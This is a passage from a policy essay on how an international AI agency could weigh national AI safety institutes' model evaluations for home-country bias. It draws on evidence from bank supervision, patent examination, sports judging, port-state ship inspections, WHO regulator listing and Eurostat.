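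Losses on the loans did not change in the same way, so the ECB's banks had not simply begun to make riskier ones.

The figures from before the takeover are more troubling for the German authorities:

| Large banks compared with small ones, same borrower | Under the German authorities | After the ECB took over the large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 8.2 percentage points lower | No significant difference |
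| Estimated chance of default | 2.2% lower | No significant difference |
| Actual loss rate | 0.6 percentage points higher | No significant difference |

German supervisors let large banks report less risk than small banks on the same borrowers, even though the large banks were losing more. The losses make this stronger evidence than a difference in strictness alone, because they show which estimates were too optimistic.

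Haselmann and colleagues attribute the favouritism to self-interest, such as hopes of a job or a large bank's ability to lobby. They reason that supervisors who wanted to protect the local economy would have favoured troubled banks, and they found no sign of that. This is the least convincing part of the study, because a government might treat its largest banks as national champions whether or not they are in trouble, which would produce the same pattern. The American study tested the job explanation more directly and found nothing to support it.

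The ECB examines each bank through a joint team that includes supervisors from the bank's own country but is led by someone from another. Among banks of similar size and complexity, Haselmann and colleagues found that risk weights rose by about 2% more where the team had a slightly smaller share of local supervisors. A team's composition can therefore affect its findings even when an international body is in charge.

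The ECB treated banks more equally, but its distance from them seems to have left it knowing less about them. The researchers scored how well risk models separated borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). At the largest banks under the ECB, the score fell from 0.634 to 0.614, while at the banks that stayed with the German authorities, it rose from 0.518 to 0.585.

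The banks that moved were much larger than those that did not, with average assets of €205 billion against €24 billion, so something else might have affected large banks at the same time. In one of several checks, the researchers split the smaller banks at €15 billion and found no similar jump among the larger half. That makes another cause less likely, but the main results come from only 43 banks in one country.

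### Patent offices and foreign inventors

Patent research compares how patent offices treat domestic and foreign inventors, a comparison that neither banking study makes for supervisors and firms. International treaties require patent offices to treat inventors of all nationalities alike, and inventors often apply for the same patent in several countries.

In *Determinants of International Patent Examination Outcomes*, Palangkaraya, Jensen and Webster studied more than 70,000 applications to the European and Japanese patent offices for inventions already patented in the United States. The American patent gave some assurance that an invention was worth protecting, but whether the inventor lived locally was still one of the main influences on the outcome, along with the invention's quality and the applicant's identity.

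In *Patent examination outcomes and the national treatment principle* (2014), the same researchers, Webster, Jensen and Palangkaraya, used a matched sample of 47,947 applications to the European and Japanese offices and again found that domestic inventors were more likely to get a patent. They and other colleagues then studied the world's five largest patent offices, and *Who Monitors TRIPS* (de Rassenfosse, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) also reports a bias towards local inventors. In a later version, de Rassenfosse and colleagues add that inventors can reduce some of the bias by applying through the Patent Cooperation Treaty, a common procedure for international applications.

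The main weakness of this work is that an office's grant rate depends partly on the applicants. Suppose the Japanese office raises the same objections to a Japanese firm and a German one. The Japanese firm expects large sales at home, so it pays its lawyers to argue. The German firm expects few sales in Japan, so it gives up and gets no patent, even though the examiner treated both firms alike.

Petit, van Pottelsberghe and Gimeno Fabra (2021) followed 2,400 inventions, each submitted to the American, European and Japanese patent offices, through the main stages of examination. They found no evidence of national bias at any of the three offices.

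Their measure suits the question better because it is closer to what the examiner did, but their sample is much smaller, so a modest bias is easier to miss. There is good evidence that domestic inventors do better in Europe and Japan, but how much of their advantage comes from the examiners is uncertain. Comparing AI institutes by counting passes and failures could run into the same problem, since a developer may put more effort into fixing a model for its home institute than for a foreign one.

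### Does a bigger industrial stake mean more bias?

China's patent office allows a more direct test, because the government has published a list of technologies it considers strategic. De Rassenfosse and Raiteri (2020), in *Technology protectionism and the patent system*, examined about half a million applications there. They counted a field as strategic if it was in China's national science and technology programme for 2006 to 2020, according to ITIF (2016), an American think tank that summarised an early version of the paper.

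In that early work, de Rassenfosse and Raiteri found "no, or only weak" evidence of bias against foreigners overall. The strategic fields were different. There, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2020), foreign applications were 54% more likely to be rejected, compared with a base rate of 16.6%:

16.6% × 1.54 ≈ 25.6%

The office would reject about nine more applications in every hundred. Sciena's *Are Chinese politics a threat to the patent system* (2021) names the industries concerned as telecommunications and biotechnology.

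The contrast between fields is more persuasive than the figure of 54% alone. Foreign applicants in China may struggle with the language or have less reason to persist, but that would be true in every field. An explanation that doesn't involve the government's priorities has to account for why the gap is concentrated in the strategic ones. Foreign telecommunications firms might file unusually ambitious applications, for example. De Rassenfosse and Raiteri partly addressed this by controlling for how the same applications fared in other countries.

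The result doesn't prove that the Chinese government deliberately denies foreigners patents so that domestic firms can use their inventions, though ITIF treats it as proof. Examiners may have had instructions, or they may have absorbed the government's priorities without any. The effect on a foreign firm is the same either way, but a rule against political instructions would help only if examiners had been given them.

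The banking studies show a similar pattern. State examiners were more lenient when unemployment was high, and German supervisors favoured the largest banks. In all three countries the bias was greater where the assessor's government had more at stake. Advanced AI is now a strategic field for the United States, Britain and China, so there is reason to expect some bias in their institutes. It would be a mistake to apply the 54% figure to them, though, because the size of the effect depends on the office, the subject and how much discretion examiners have.

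### Judges in ski jumping and figure skating

In sports where several judges score the same performance, economists can compare the scores of judges who share the athlete's nationality with the scores of those who don't. Zitzewitz (2006) did this for ski jumping and figure skating in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, and found that judges scored their compatriots higher than the other judges did. The bias varied with the importance of the event, the scrutiny it received and how subjective the scoring was.

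A later study of ski jumping found a deviation of 0.22 points for one country from nationalism alone, according to Science Norway, a research news site. This is a large bias, because judges' scores for a single jump usually have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. The bias was stronger among judges from countries with more corruption. Braeunig (2025), a review of research on sports judging, also cites evidence from gymnastics and dressage.

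A panel dilutes one judge's bias. If five judges' scores were simply averaged, an extra 0.22 points from one judge would raise the result by 0.044. The other four judges' behavior can matter more. In ski jumping, Zitzewitz found that the other judges compensated for a colleague's nationalism, bringing the result closer to a fair one. In figure skating, judges appeared to trade votes and score in blocs, so a skater could gain from several countries' support.

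These reactions also affect the measured bias, which is the gap between the home judge's score and those of the rest of the panel. The gap overstates how much the home judge inflated the score if the other judges mark the athlete down to compensate, and understates it if they are allies who mark the athlete up. A panel made up entirely of allies might show no gap. A comparison of American and British reports on American AI models would have the same weakness. Britain's access to the models depends on American goodwill, so agreement between the two institutes would not rule out leniency by both.

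Ski jumping and figure skating also chose their Olympic judges differently. In *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, written for a general audience, Zitzewitz (2014) reports that the international ski federation picked the least biased judges, while the national figure skating federations sent the most biased. According to Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014), Zitzewitz thought the selection affected judges' behaviour long before the Olympics. Ski jumping judges showed less nationalism at minor events, apparently to protect their chances of selection, while figure skating judges showed more, possibly because of pressure from their federations.

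Two sports are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. For instance, a ski jumper's score depends partly on measured distance, while a skater's depends entirely on judges. But the explanation is plausible, because people tend to please whoever decides their next appointment, and the ECB's results also suggest that it matters where supervisors come from. This is a reason for an international AI agency to choose its own evaluators, or at least to reject those that a government nominates. Each government currently appoints the head of its own institute, and the removal of Collin Burns showed CAISI's staff how much an appointment can depend on politics.

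### European merger control: a search that found little

Researchers sometimes find no home bias where people expect it. Large mergers that affect the EU need the European Commission's approval, even when both companies are foreign. In 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the American authorities had cleared it. Critics have long accused the Commission of targeting American buyers and helping to create European champions.

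In *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism*, Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018) tested the accusation that the European Commission uses merger control for protectionism. They note that the accusation relied on a few famous anecdotes, and they assembled data on more than 5,000 mergers reported to the Commission between 1990 and 2014. Bradford (2023), in *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism*, summarizes the result as no evidence of systematic protectionism.

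The data are limited to mergers that companies reported. If American firms expected unfair treatment and abandoned their riskier plans, the remaining cases would look as if the Commission had treated everyone equally. Share prices also provide some contrary evidence. The Commission seems to have been tougher on foreign buyers when investors expected European rivals to lose from the deal. A concern for competition does not easily explain this pattern, because rivals usually lose when a merger makes a market more competitive. Both results can be right if protectionism affected some cases, but too few to show up in the overall record.

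Unlike the national bodies in the other studies, the Commission answers to many governments whose interests often conflict. For example, a merger that creates a French champion may worry Germany. This may explain why the Commission appears fairer than those bodies. It would be risky to assume that an institute belonging to a single government, such as CAISI or CAICT, would be as fair.

### Why nobody has measured it for AI institutes

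No comparable estimate of home bias seems to exist for AI institutes. In principle, it should be easier to produce than the one for banks, because two institutes can test identical copies of a model on the same day, whereas a bank changes between a state examination and the federal one that follows.

The main obstacle to measuring home bias in AI testing is the lack of models that a home institute and a foreign one have both tested, separately and in comparable ways, with results that name the model. CAISI and UK AISI have both reported on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, but those models are foreign to both institutes. They published their 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, so readers can't compare two independent verdicts. UK AISI's later reports on American models have no CAISI counterpart, and CAICT publishes its ratings without naming the models.

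A useful estimate would also need many more models than the institutes have covered. Suppose that a home institute's bias is a third of the standard deviation of the differences between its ratings and a foreign institute's. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about:

(2.8 ÷ 0.33)² ≈ 70 models

That number covers home models alone. A study would also need foreign models, to check that the home institute was not simply more lenient with everyone. CAISI's total of some 40 evaluations by May 2026 would be too few even if it had published them all. Several versions of one developer's model are not independent cases, so the real requirement would be higher. A very large bias would show up in fewer models, but so far there are hardly any suitable pairs.

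The institutes also don't use a common scale. Bank examiners all rate from 1 to 5 under the same rules, but nobody can convert CAISI's points, UK AISI's success rates and CAICT's risk classes into one another. Shared tests would solve part of this problem, but they would help least with decisions that require judgement, such as whether safeguards are adequate. The management ratings of American banks suggest that those decisions leave the most room for bias.

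Selective publication is harder to detect than biased scoring. An examiner has to rate every bank due for examination, a patent office has to decide on every application that inventors pursue, and a judge has to score every jump, but an AI institute can test a model and publish nothing. If CAISI withheld its worst results on American models and reported the rest accurately, researchers comparing the published scores would find no bias. They would need a list of every completed test, including the unpublished ones.

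Open-weight models are the most practical place to start measuring this bias. CAISI, UK AISI and CAICT could each run the same tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss and on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and send the results to a third party before seeing each other's. This method might underestimate the bias for closed models, since each institute would know that anyone could repeat its tests on the open ones.

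## How an international agency could weigh a national institute's report

An international AI agency could give each national institute's report more or less weight depending on who wrote it and what they found. It would have to use these reports before anyone had measured how biased they were. If it accepted every report without adjustment, it would pass any leniency on to the countries that relied on the agency. If it ignored every institute with a conflict of interest, it would know very little about the leading models, because their home governments have the best access to them.

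### Why good and bad news deserve different weight

Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that an institute either clears a model or reports that it is dangerous (an adverse finding). A neutral institute clears 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. A lenient institute, testing models made in its own country, clears 50% of dangerous models and 98% of safe ones. These figures are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe:

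| | Neutral institute | Lenient institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models cleared | 10% of 200 = 20 | 50% of 200 = 100 |
| Safe models cleared | 90% of 800 = 720 | 98% of 800 = 784 |
| **Chance of danger after a clearance** | 20 ÷ 740 ≈ 3% | 100 ÷ 884 ≈ 11% |
| Dangerous models with an adverse finding | 200 − 20 = 180 | 200 − 100 = 100 |
| Safe models with an adverse finding | 800 − 720 = 80 | 800 − 784 = 16 |
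| **Chance of danger after an adverse finding** | 180 ÷ 260 ≈ 69% | 100 ÷ 116 ≈ 86% |

The lenient institute clears half of the dangerous models, so its clearance is weaker evidence that a model is safe. But it rarely reports a safe domestic model as dangerous, which makes its adverse findings stronger evidence. An agency that discounted all of the institute's reports would therefore give the adverse findings too little weight.

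The agency can get the same results by multiplying the odds of danger, which start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The multiplier is the chance that the institute would issue its finding for a dangerous model, divided by the chance that it would issue the same finding for a safe one. A clearance from the neutral institute multiplies the odds by 10/90, or one ninth, while a clearance from the lenient institute multiplies them by 50/98, or about half. An adverse finding multiplies the odds by 9 if it comes from the neutral institute and by 25 if it comes from the lenient one.

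If a national institute is harsh on a rival country's models, its clearances deserve more weight than its adverse findings. Suppose 200 of 1,000 foreign models are dangerous, and the institute clears only 2% of the dangerous ones and 50% of the safe ones. Of the 404 models it clears, 4 are dangerous, or 1%. Of the 596 that receive adverse findings, 196 are dangerous, or 33%. CAISI's reports do not establish that it is harsh on Chinese models, but if it were, its finding that no publicly known hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2 would deserve more weight than its criticisms of the same model.

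The agency can allow for the possibility that an institute is lenient without proving it. If it thinks the neutral and lenient descriptions are equally likely, it can average their clearance rates, which gives 30% for dangerous models and 94% for safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous is then about 7% after a clearance and 74% after an adverse finding.

The agency does have to distinguish a lenient institute from an incompetent one. If an institute clears half of all models, whether safe or dangerous, a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous before the report still has a 20% chance after it, so the institute's adverse findings deserve no extra weight.

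These figures could also help the agency decide which models to retest. It would find about one dangerous model in every nine cleared by the lenient institute, but only one in every 37 cleared by the neutral institute.

### Estimating the size of the bias

To estimate bias, the agency needs at least two institutes that have tested each other's home models. Suppose institutes A and B score one model from each country, with higher scores for safer models:

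| | A's home model | B's home model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute A | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Institute B | 72 | 64 | 8 |

Both institutes think A's model is safer, but they disagree about how much safer. Subtracting one gap from the other gives the total home bias:

(80 − 60) − (72 − 64) = 12 points

The calculation works because each score combines the model's real quality, the institute's general strictness and any bonus for a home model. A's strictness affects both of its scores equally, so it cancels out when the agency takes the gap between them, and the same is true for B. The difference in quality between the models appears in both gaps, so subtracting one gap from the other removes it and leaves only the two bonuses.

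The agency can't tell from these four scores how many of the 12 points came from A and how many from B. A might have added all 12 to its own model while B scored both models fairly, or each might have added six to its own. Marking down the rival's model has the same effect as marking up one's own, so "bonus" here covers both.

A third institute, C, could settle the matter if it had no home firm. Suppose C scores A's model 75 and B's model 62, a gap of 13 points. If that is the true difference, A's bias is 20 − 13 = 7 points and B's is 13 − 8 = 5. C can be stricter or more generous overall than the other institutes without affecting the result, because the calculation uses only the difference between its two scores.

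C has to be neutral between the two countries, which is a harder condition to meet than having no AI industry. If C depended on A's government for access and favoured A's model by four points, the true gap would be nine points. A's bias would then be 11 points and B's only one. UK AISI would be a doubtful choice for C when comparing American and Chinese models, because it depends on American goodwill. An institute in a country with less to lose might be more neutral, but it would probably have less access and fewer skilled staff.

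### What could make the estimate wrong

Four scores are too few to be reliable. GLM-5.2's two published scores on ExploitBench, for example, differed by three percentage points. If each of the four scores typically had an error of three points, the typical error in the total bias would be:

√(3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = 6 points

If the measured bias is 12 points, the true bias could then easily be anywhere from 0 to 24. Averaging the results from nine such pairs of models would reduce the typical error to two points if their errors were independent, but two versions of the same model tend to have similar faults.

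Unequal access could hide bias. Institute A may receive its home firm's model months early and with the filters off, while institute B gets only a few days with the public version. B will then probably find fewer faults and give a higher score than it would have with full access. If poor access raised B's score for that model from 67 to 72, the true total bias was 17 points, not 12.

The agency could reduce this problem by comparing only tests done with similar access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for private audits. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. Marking each national report with a similar level would show whether a good score came from a thorough examination.

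Secrecy is harder to correct for, because the agency can only compare the results it receives.

Politics could also make an estimate of an institute's bias out of date. In the same year, the American government has treated Anthropic both as an opponent and as a firm it wanted to work with. If an institute scored one home firm ten points too high and another ten points too low, its average bias would be zero, but both reports would be misleading. The agency would need a recent, separate estimate for each firm, which would leave even fewer models to base each estimate on.

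### How European ports grade flag states

Port inspectors have long checked other governments' certificates. The country that registers a merchant ship, known as its flag state, is responsible for certifying that the ship is safe. Flag states earn fees from shipowners, so they have a reason to be lenient. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), European countries and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those with serious faults. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) records 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions in 2025.

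Each year the organisation puts flag states on a White, Grey or Black List according to the previous three years of inspections. It allows a detention rate of 7%, plus a margin for bad luck. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives the formula for the highest number of detentions a flag state can have without going on the Black List:

limit = N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

N is the number of inspections and p is the allowed detention rate, 7%. The square root measures how much the number of detentions would normally vary by chance. Setting z to 1.645 makes the margin wide enough that a flag state with a true rate of 7% would exceed the limit only about 5% of the time. The 0.5 adjusts for detentions being whole numbers.

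Inspectors examined ships registered in Belize 259 times between 2023 and 2025, so its limit was:

259 × 0.07 + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(259 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 18.1 + 0.5 + 6.8 = 25.4

They detained 35, which put Belize on the Black List. The formula for the White List subtracts the margin instead of adding it, and Belize would have needed 10 or fewer detentions to qualify.

The margin protects countries with few inspections. Tunisia had five detentions in 31 inspections, a rate of 16%, and is on the Grey List. Palau's rate was only 12%, but it is on the Black List because it had 517 inspections, which makes bad luck a much less likely explanation. The organisation doesn't list countries with fewer than 30 inspections. By that standard, no AI institute has published enough results on its home firms to receive a grade.

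The present lists remain valid until 6 July 2027, according to Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List*. A simpler method will then replace the formula. Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes this method for recognised organisations (ROs), which certify ships on behalf of flag states, and says it is consistent with the one for flag states. ROs with a detention rate below the overall average will be rated high performance, and those with at least twice the average will be rated low. ROs will not be ranked within a category, because the list exists only to help inspectors choose which ships to examine.

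Under the Paris system, a poor grade makes inspectors more likely to board a ship, but they detain it only for faults they find on board. An AI agency could similarly use an institute's record to choose which models to retest, but it should not declare a model unsafe because that record is poor.

The Paris lists have a weakness that an AI agency's retests might share. Inspectors choose riskier ships, so a flag's detention rate doesn't describe its whole fleet. If an AI agency mainly retested models assessed by institutes it already distrusted, it would find more errors by those institutes, partly because it had checked more of their work. Retesting some models at random would give a fairer comparison.

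The biggest difference between inspecting ships and assessing AI models is that a ship has to enter port to unload, and inspectors can then go aboard. An international AI agency would have that kind of access only to open-weight models.

### How the World Health Organization lists regulators

Many countries can't examine every new medicine themselves and rely on foreign regulators' decisions. The World Health Organization (WHO) helps them decide which regulators to trust. WHO (2025) defines a "WHO Listed Authority" as an authority that meets its requirements after benchmarking and a performance evaluation. In August 2025, WHO added the Canadian, Japanese and British regulators, bringing the total to 39.

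WHO's list gives more detail than a single grade for each country. Its entry for Austria, for instance, names the types of medicine covered and the functions in which the regulator qualifies, such as authorising medicines, inspecting manufacturers and watching for side effects. The list also has a column for renewal dates, so a listing need not be permanent.

WHO began extending the system to medical devices in July 2026. *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 12 regulators are on an interim list and may gain full status after evaluation. Other countries' regulators can refer to a listed authority's reviews when deciding whether to approve a device.

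An AI agency could list institutes in the same way. It might trust one for cyber tests but not for judging whether safeguards are adequate. It could also distinguish between an institute's work on foreign and domestic models. Governments would accept such a list more easily than a ranking, since an institute could qualify in one subject while it improved in another.

An evaluation of an institute's skills and procedures might miss favouritism unless the evaluators also compared its decisions on home and foreign products.

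Another model comes from commercial testing, where international networks check the bodies that accredit laboratories so that a buyer in one country can accept a test from another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability (2026)* recommends extending these networks to AI. This would help with competence and method, but accreditation has the same weakness as WHO's list when a competent assessor has a stake in the result.

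### How Eurostat questions deficit figures

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, deals with a conflict of interest every six months. EU governments must keep their budget deficits within agreed limits, and they report the figures used to check whether they have. Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 2.9% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026) gives totals based on those national reports.

Eurostat questions governments about their figures rather than subtracting a fixed amount from the figures of those it distrusts. The European Commission's *Reporting to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes the autumn 2025 round, in which governments had to report before 1 October. Eurostat sent all 27 countries one set of questions by 7 October and another by 13 October. It then sent a third set to ten countries, a fourth to six and a fifth to four, before publishing the figures on 21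 October. Its staff also visit each country about every two years.

If the answers do not satisfy Eurostat, it can amend the figure or publish it with a reservation, a public statement of what it doubts. In October 2024 it expressed a reservation about the year in which Estonia had recorded some military spending. Estonia's statisticians then recorded the spending under 2023, and Eurostat withdrew the reservation in April 2025.

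A reservation is fairer than a discount because it identifies a particular problem, and the government can have the reservation removed by fixing that problem. An AI agency could publish an institute's report on a model from its own country with a reservation such as "the institute tested the model for only three days" or "the developer has changed the safeguards since the test". Countries using the report could then decide whether the problem mattered for their purposes.

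Eurostat expressed no reservations about the 2025 reports and amended none of them. The Commission credits Eurostat's visits and questions with improving the data, but Eurostat is the Commission's own statistical office. The lack of reservations could also reflect reluctance to embarrass governments, although Eurostat publishes the national tables, so outsiders can check them. Since 2016 it has also published its letters of advice without first asking the government concerned.

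Eurostat can insist on answers because EU law requires governments to supply the data. An AI agency would need a similar obligation in its founding treaty. Without one, a government could ignore the agency's questions, and the agency would have no way to resolve its reservations about the institute's report.

### Certifying governments instead of firms

The agency might also avoid judging individual models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's AI regulation meets agreed minimum standards. National regulators would still deal with the firms. Two of the paper's 12 authors worked for Microsoft, which would gain from similar rules everywhere, though small countries would gain too.

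Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. The organisation could make enforcing these bans a condition of certification. A country that ignored a powerful neighbour's violation would then risk losing its own certificate.

Trager and colleagues worry that states will weaken regulation to give their firms an advantage. Their proposal would reduce that incentive by threatening those states with the loss of export markets. Leaving oversight of firms to national regulators also reduces the risk that a foreign government will use inspections to steal a developer's secrets. The international organisation could monitor firms directly for countries that asked, which would help those that can't afford an institute.

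But a certificate for a country is weak evidence that a particular report is sound, just as the FAA's general competence was weak evidence that it was right to approve the 737 MAX.

Other countries also probably wouldn't enforce the bans against the largest producers. The United States and Britain don't currently give their institutes the power to demand access to a model, so either might fail a strict standard. If the United States failed, few governments would stop importing everything made with American AI. The organisation would face pressure to set a standard that the United States could already meet.

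Certification would be more useful if the standard required each institute to publish a summary of every test it completes on a domestic firm's model, or explain to the agency why it has not. The agency could then check each institute against a specific requirement and still decide separately how much weight to give a particular report.

### Objections to discounting

A blanket discount would penalize honest institutes. Suppose the agency subtracts seven points from every score institute A gives a model from its own country, because it once found that A scored such models seven points too high. If A's evaluators now give a model an honest 73, the agency will read it as 66, but if they inflate the score to 80, the agency will arrive at the correct 73. A therefore has a reason to keep inflating, and its next scores will appear to justify the discount.

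The agency can reduce this problem by updating the discount as new comparisons come in, so that an institute can regain full weight. Making the rule public helps, because an institute can then see exactly what it has to do to improve. Ship Management International's *Sierra Leone Flag moves closer to Paris MoU White List* reports the Sierra Leone registry's claim that four fewer detentions over three years would have put it on the White List. The registry was promoting itself, but the formula confirms the claim, since the country had 10 detentions and the limit was just above six.

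Firms with safe models should want their home institute to be strict, because clearance from a neutral institute reassures buyers more than clearance from a lenient one. A developer that expects its model to fail wants a lenient institute, and its government may listen to it.

If foreign buyers know that criticism from a lenient institute implies an 86% chance of danger, the institute's government has more reason to stop it from publishing. The agency should still give adverse findings extra weight, but it would need a way to find out about suppressed reports.

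A government might also refuse to cooperate if an agency gave its institute's reports less weight. The White House has already interrupted access to new models for Britain, a close ally. An agency that publicly questioned CAISI's reports might stop receiving them. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that private verifiers treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that nobody gains by withholding information. An agency could do the same, and list a model as unassessed if its home government refused to share the report.

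How well that worked would depend on whether buyers cared. European ports can refuse entry to ships that inspectors repeatedly detain, which gives shipowners a reason to cooperate. But the Paris MoU reports that more ships now operate outside legitimate oversight and pass along European coasts without calling at a port. Some developers could also choose not to sell in countries that insisted on a report. The largest developers probably couldn't give up the European, Japanese and Indian markets together, though those governments might be reluctant to lose access to the best models.

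The agency would also face political pressure. It would depend on governments for money, staff and access, and the countries supplying the most important reports would have the most to lose from them. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, consider a scientific body whose member states nominate the experts, like the UN's climate panel. They point out that AI lacks a robust discipline like climate science to protect such a body from political interests. Trager and colleagues want the board to include technical experts, civil society and countries without leading AI firms, with safeguards against governments using the organisation for unrelated political ends.

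A formula fixed in advance offers some protection, because officials can't easily change it to favor a friend. Members of the Paris agreement on ship inspections suspended Russia in May 2022, but the 2025 report still grades Russian ships by the same rule as everyone else's and puts Russia on the Grey List, with five detentions in 83 inspections. Members can still influence a formula's inputs. No member is on the Black List, perhaps because their ships are better or because inspectors go easier on each other's ships. Non-members can also do well, since Japan and Singapore rank fifth and sixth.

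### Asking for the data instead

A discount is only an estimate of how far a report might be wrong, so the agency could often do better by asking for the evidence behind the report. If an institute shared its raw data, including each task, the test settings and the result of every attempt, the agency could apply its own pass mark and ignore the institute's wording. In the first example, the lenient institute's decision to clear half of the dangerous models would matter little if the agency could see those models' poor scores.

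Raw data would not reveal tests that the institute left out. Suppose a neutral institute tests a dangerous model five times and publishes only the most favourable result. It has a 10% chance of clearing the model each time, so the chance of at least one clearance is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The institute has become almost as lenient as the one in the first example without changing any scores. The real effect would be smaller because repeated tests of the same model usually give similar results, but an institute could choose among different tests as well as repeated ones.

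An institute that registered every test with the agency before starting it could not quietly drop one that went badly, because the agency would be expecting the result. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to record a plan before testing starts, including the question, the system version and the methods, and to document and justify any later changes. Reports should keep the planned tests separate from any added later. With such a plan on file, the agency could check CAISI's statement that it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the scores.

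The three methods address different weaknesses:

| Source of bias | Discounting | Raw data | Register of tests begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of what to test | Partly, if other institutes test more widely | No | Shows which subjects the institute never tested |
| Test conditions | On average | Shows the settings used | Shows any change from the plan |
| Pass mark | On average | Yes | Yes, if the plan includes it |
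| Wording | Little | Yes | No |
| Withheld results | No | No | Yes |

The agency can discount a report without anyone's permission, whereas the other methods require institutes to hand over material that their governments may consider secret. A record of a successful cyberattack could also help criminals if it leaked. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the overseeing body and a shorter statement to the public. For the most sensitive tests, the agency's staff could examine the data at the institute and take no copies. The register is much less sensitive, since an entry could be as short as "cyber test of model X, begun 3 March", with the plan kept sealed until the test was over.

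Neither method would help if an institute invented its data. To detect that, the agency would need to rerun some tests itself, as the European Commission now does with cars. Open-weight models would be the easiest to check, and an institute caught falsifying results for one of them would lose credibility on closed models too.

The agency could combine the three methods by basing the discount on openness instead of nationality. Favourable reports from an institute that registered its tests and shared its data would get full weight. Favourable reports from an institute that refused would be treated as possibly lenient, so a clearance would leave a 7% or 11% chance of danger instead of 3%. Honest institutes could then avoid the discount, and home firms would have a reason to ask their government for more openness.

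The rule would currently be of little use for American models, because CAISI is publishing no reports on them for the agency to accept or discount. The agency would have to list most of them as unassessed by their home institute and rely on UK AISI where it could. Many countries would go on using the models, but developers could not present CAISI's unpublished tests as a clearance.
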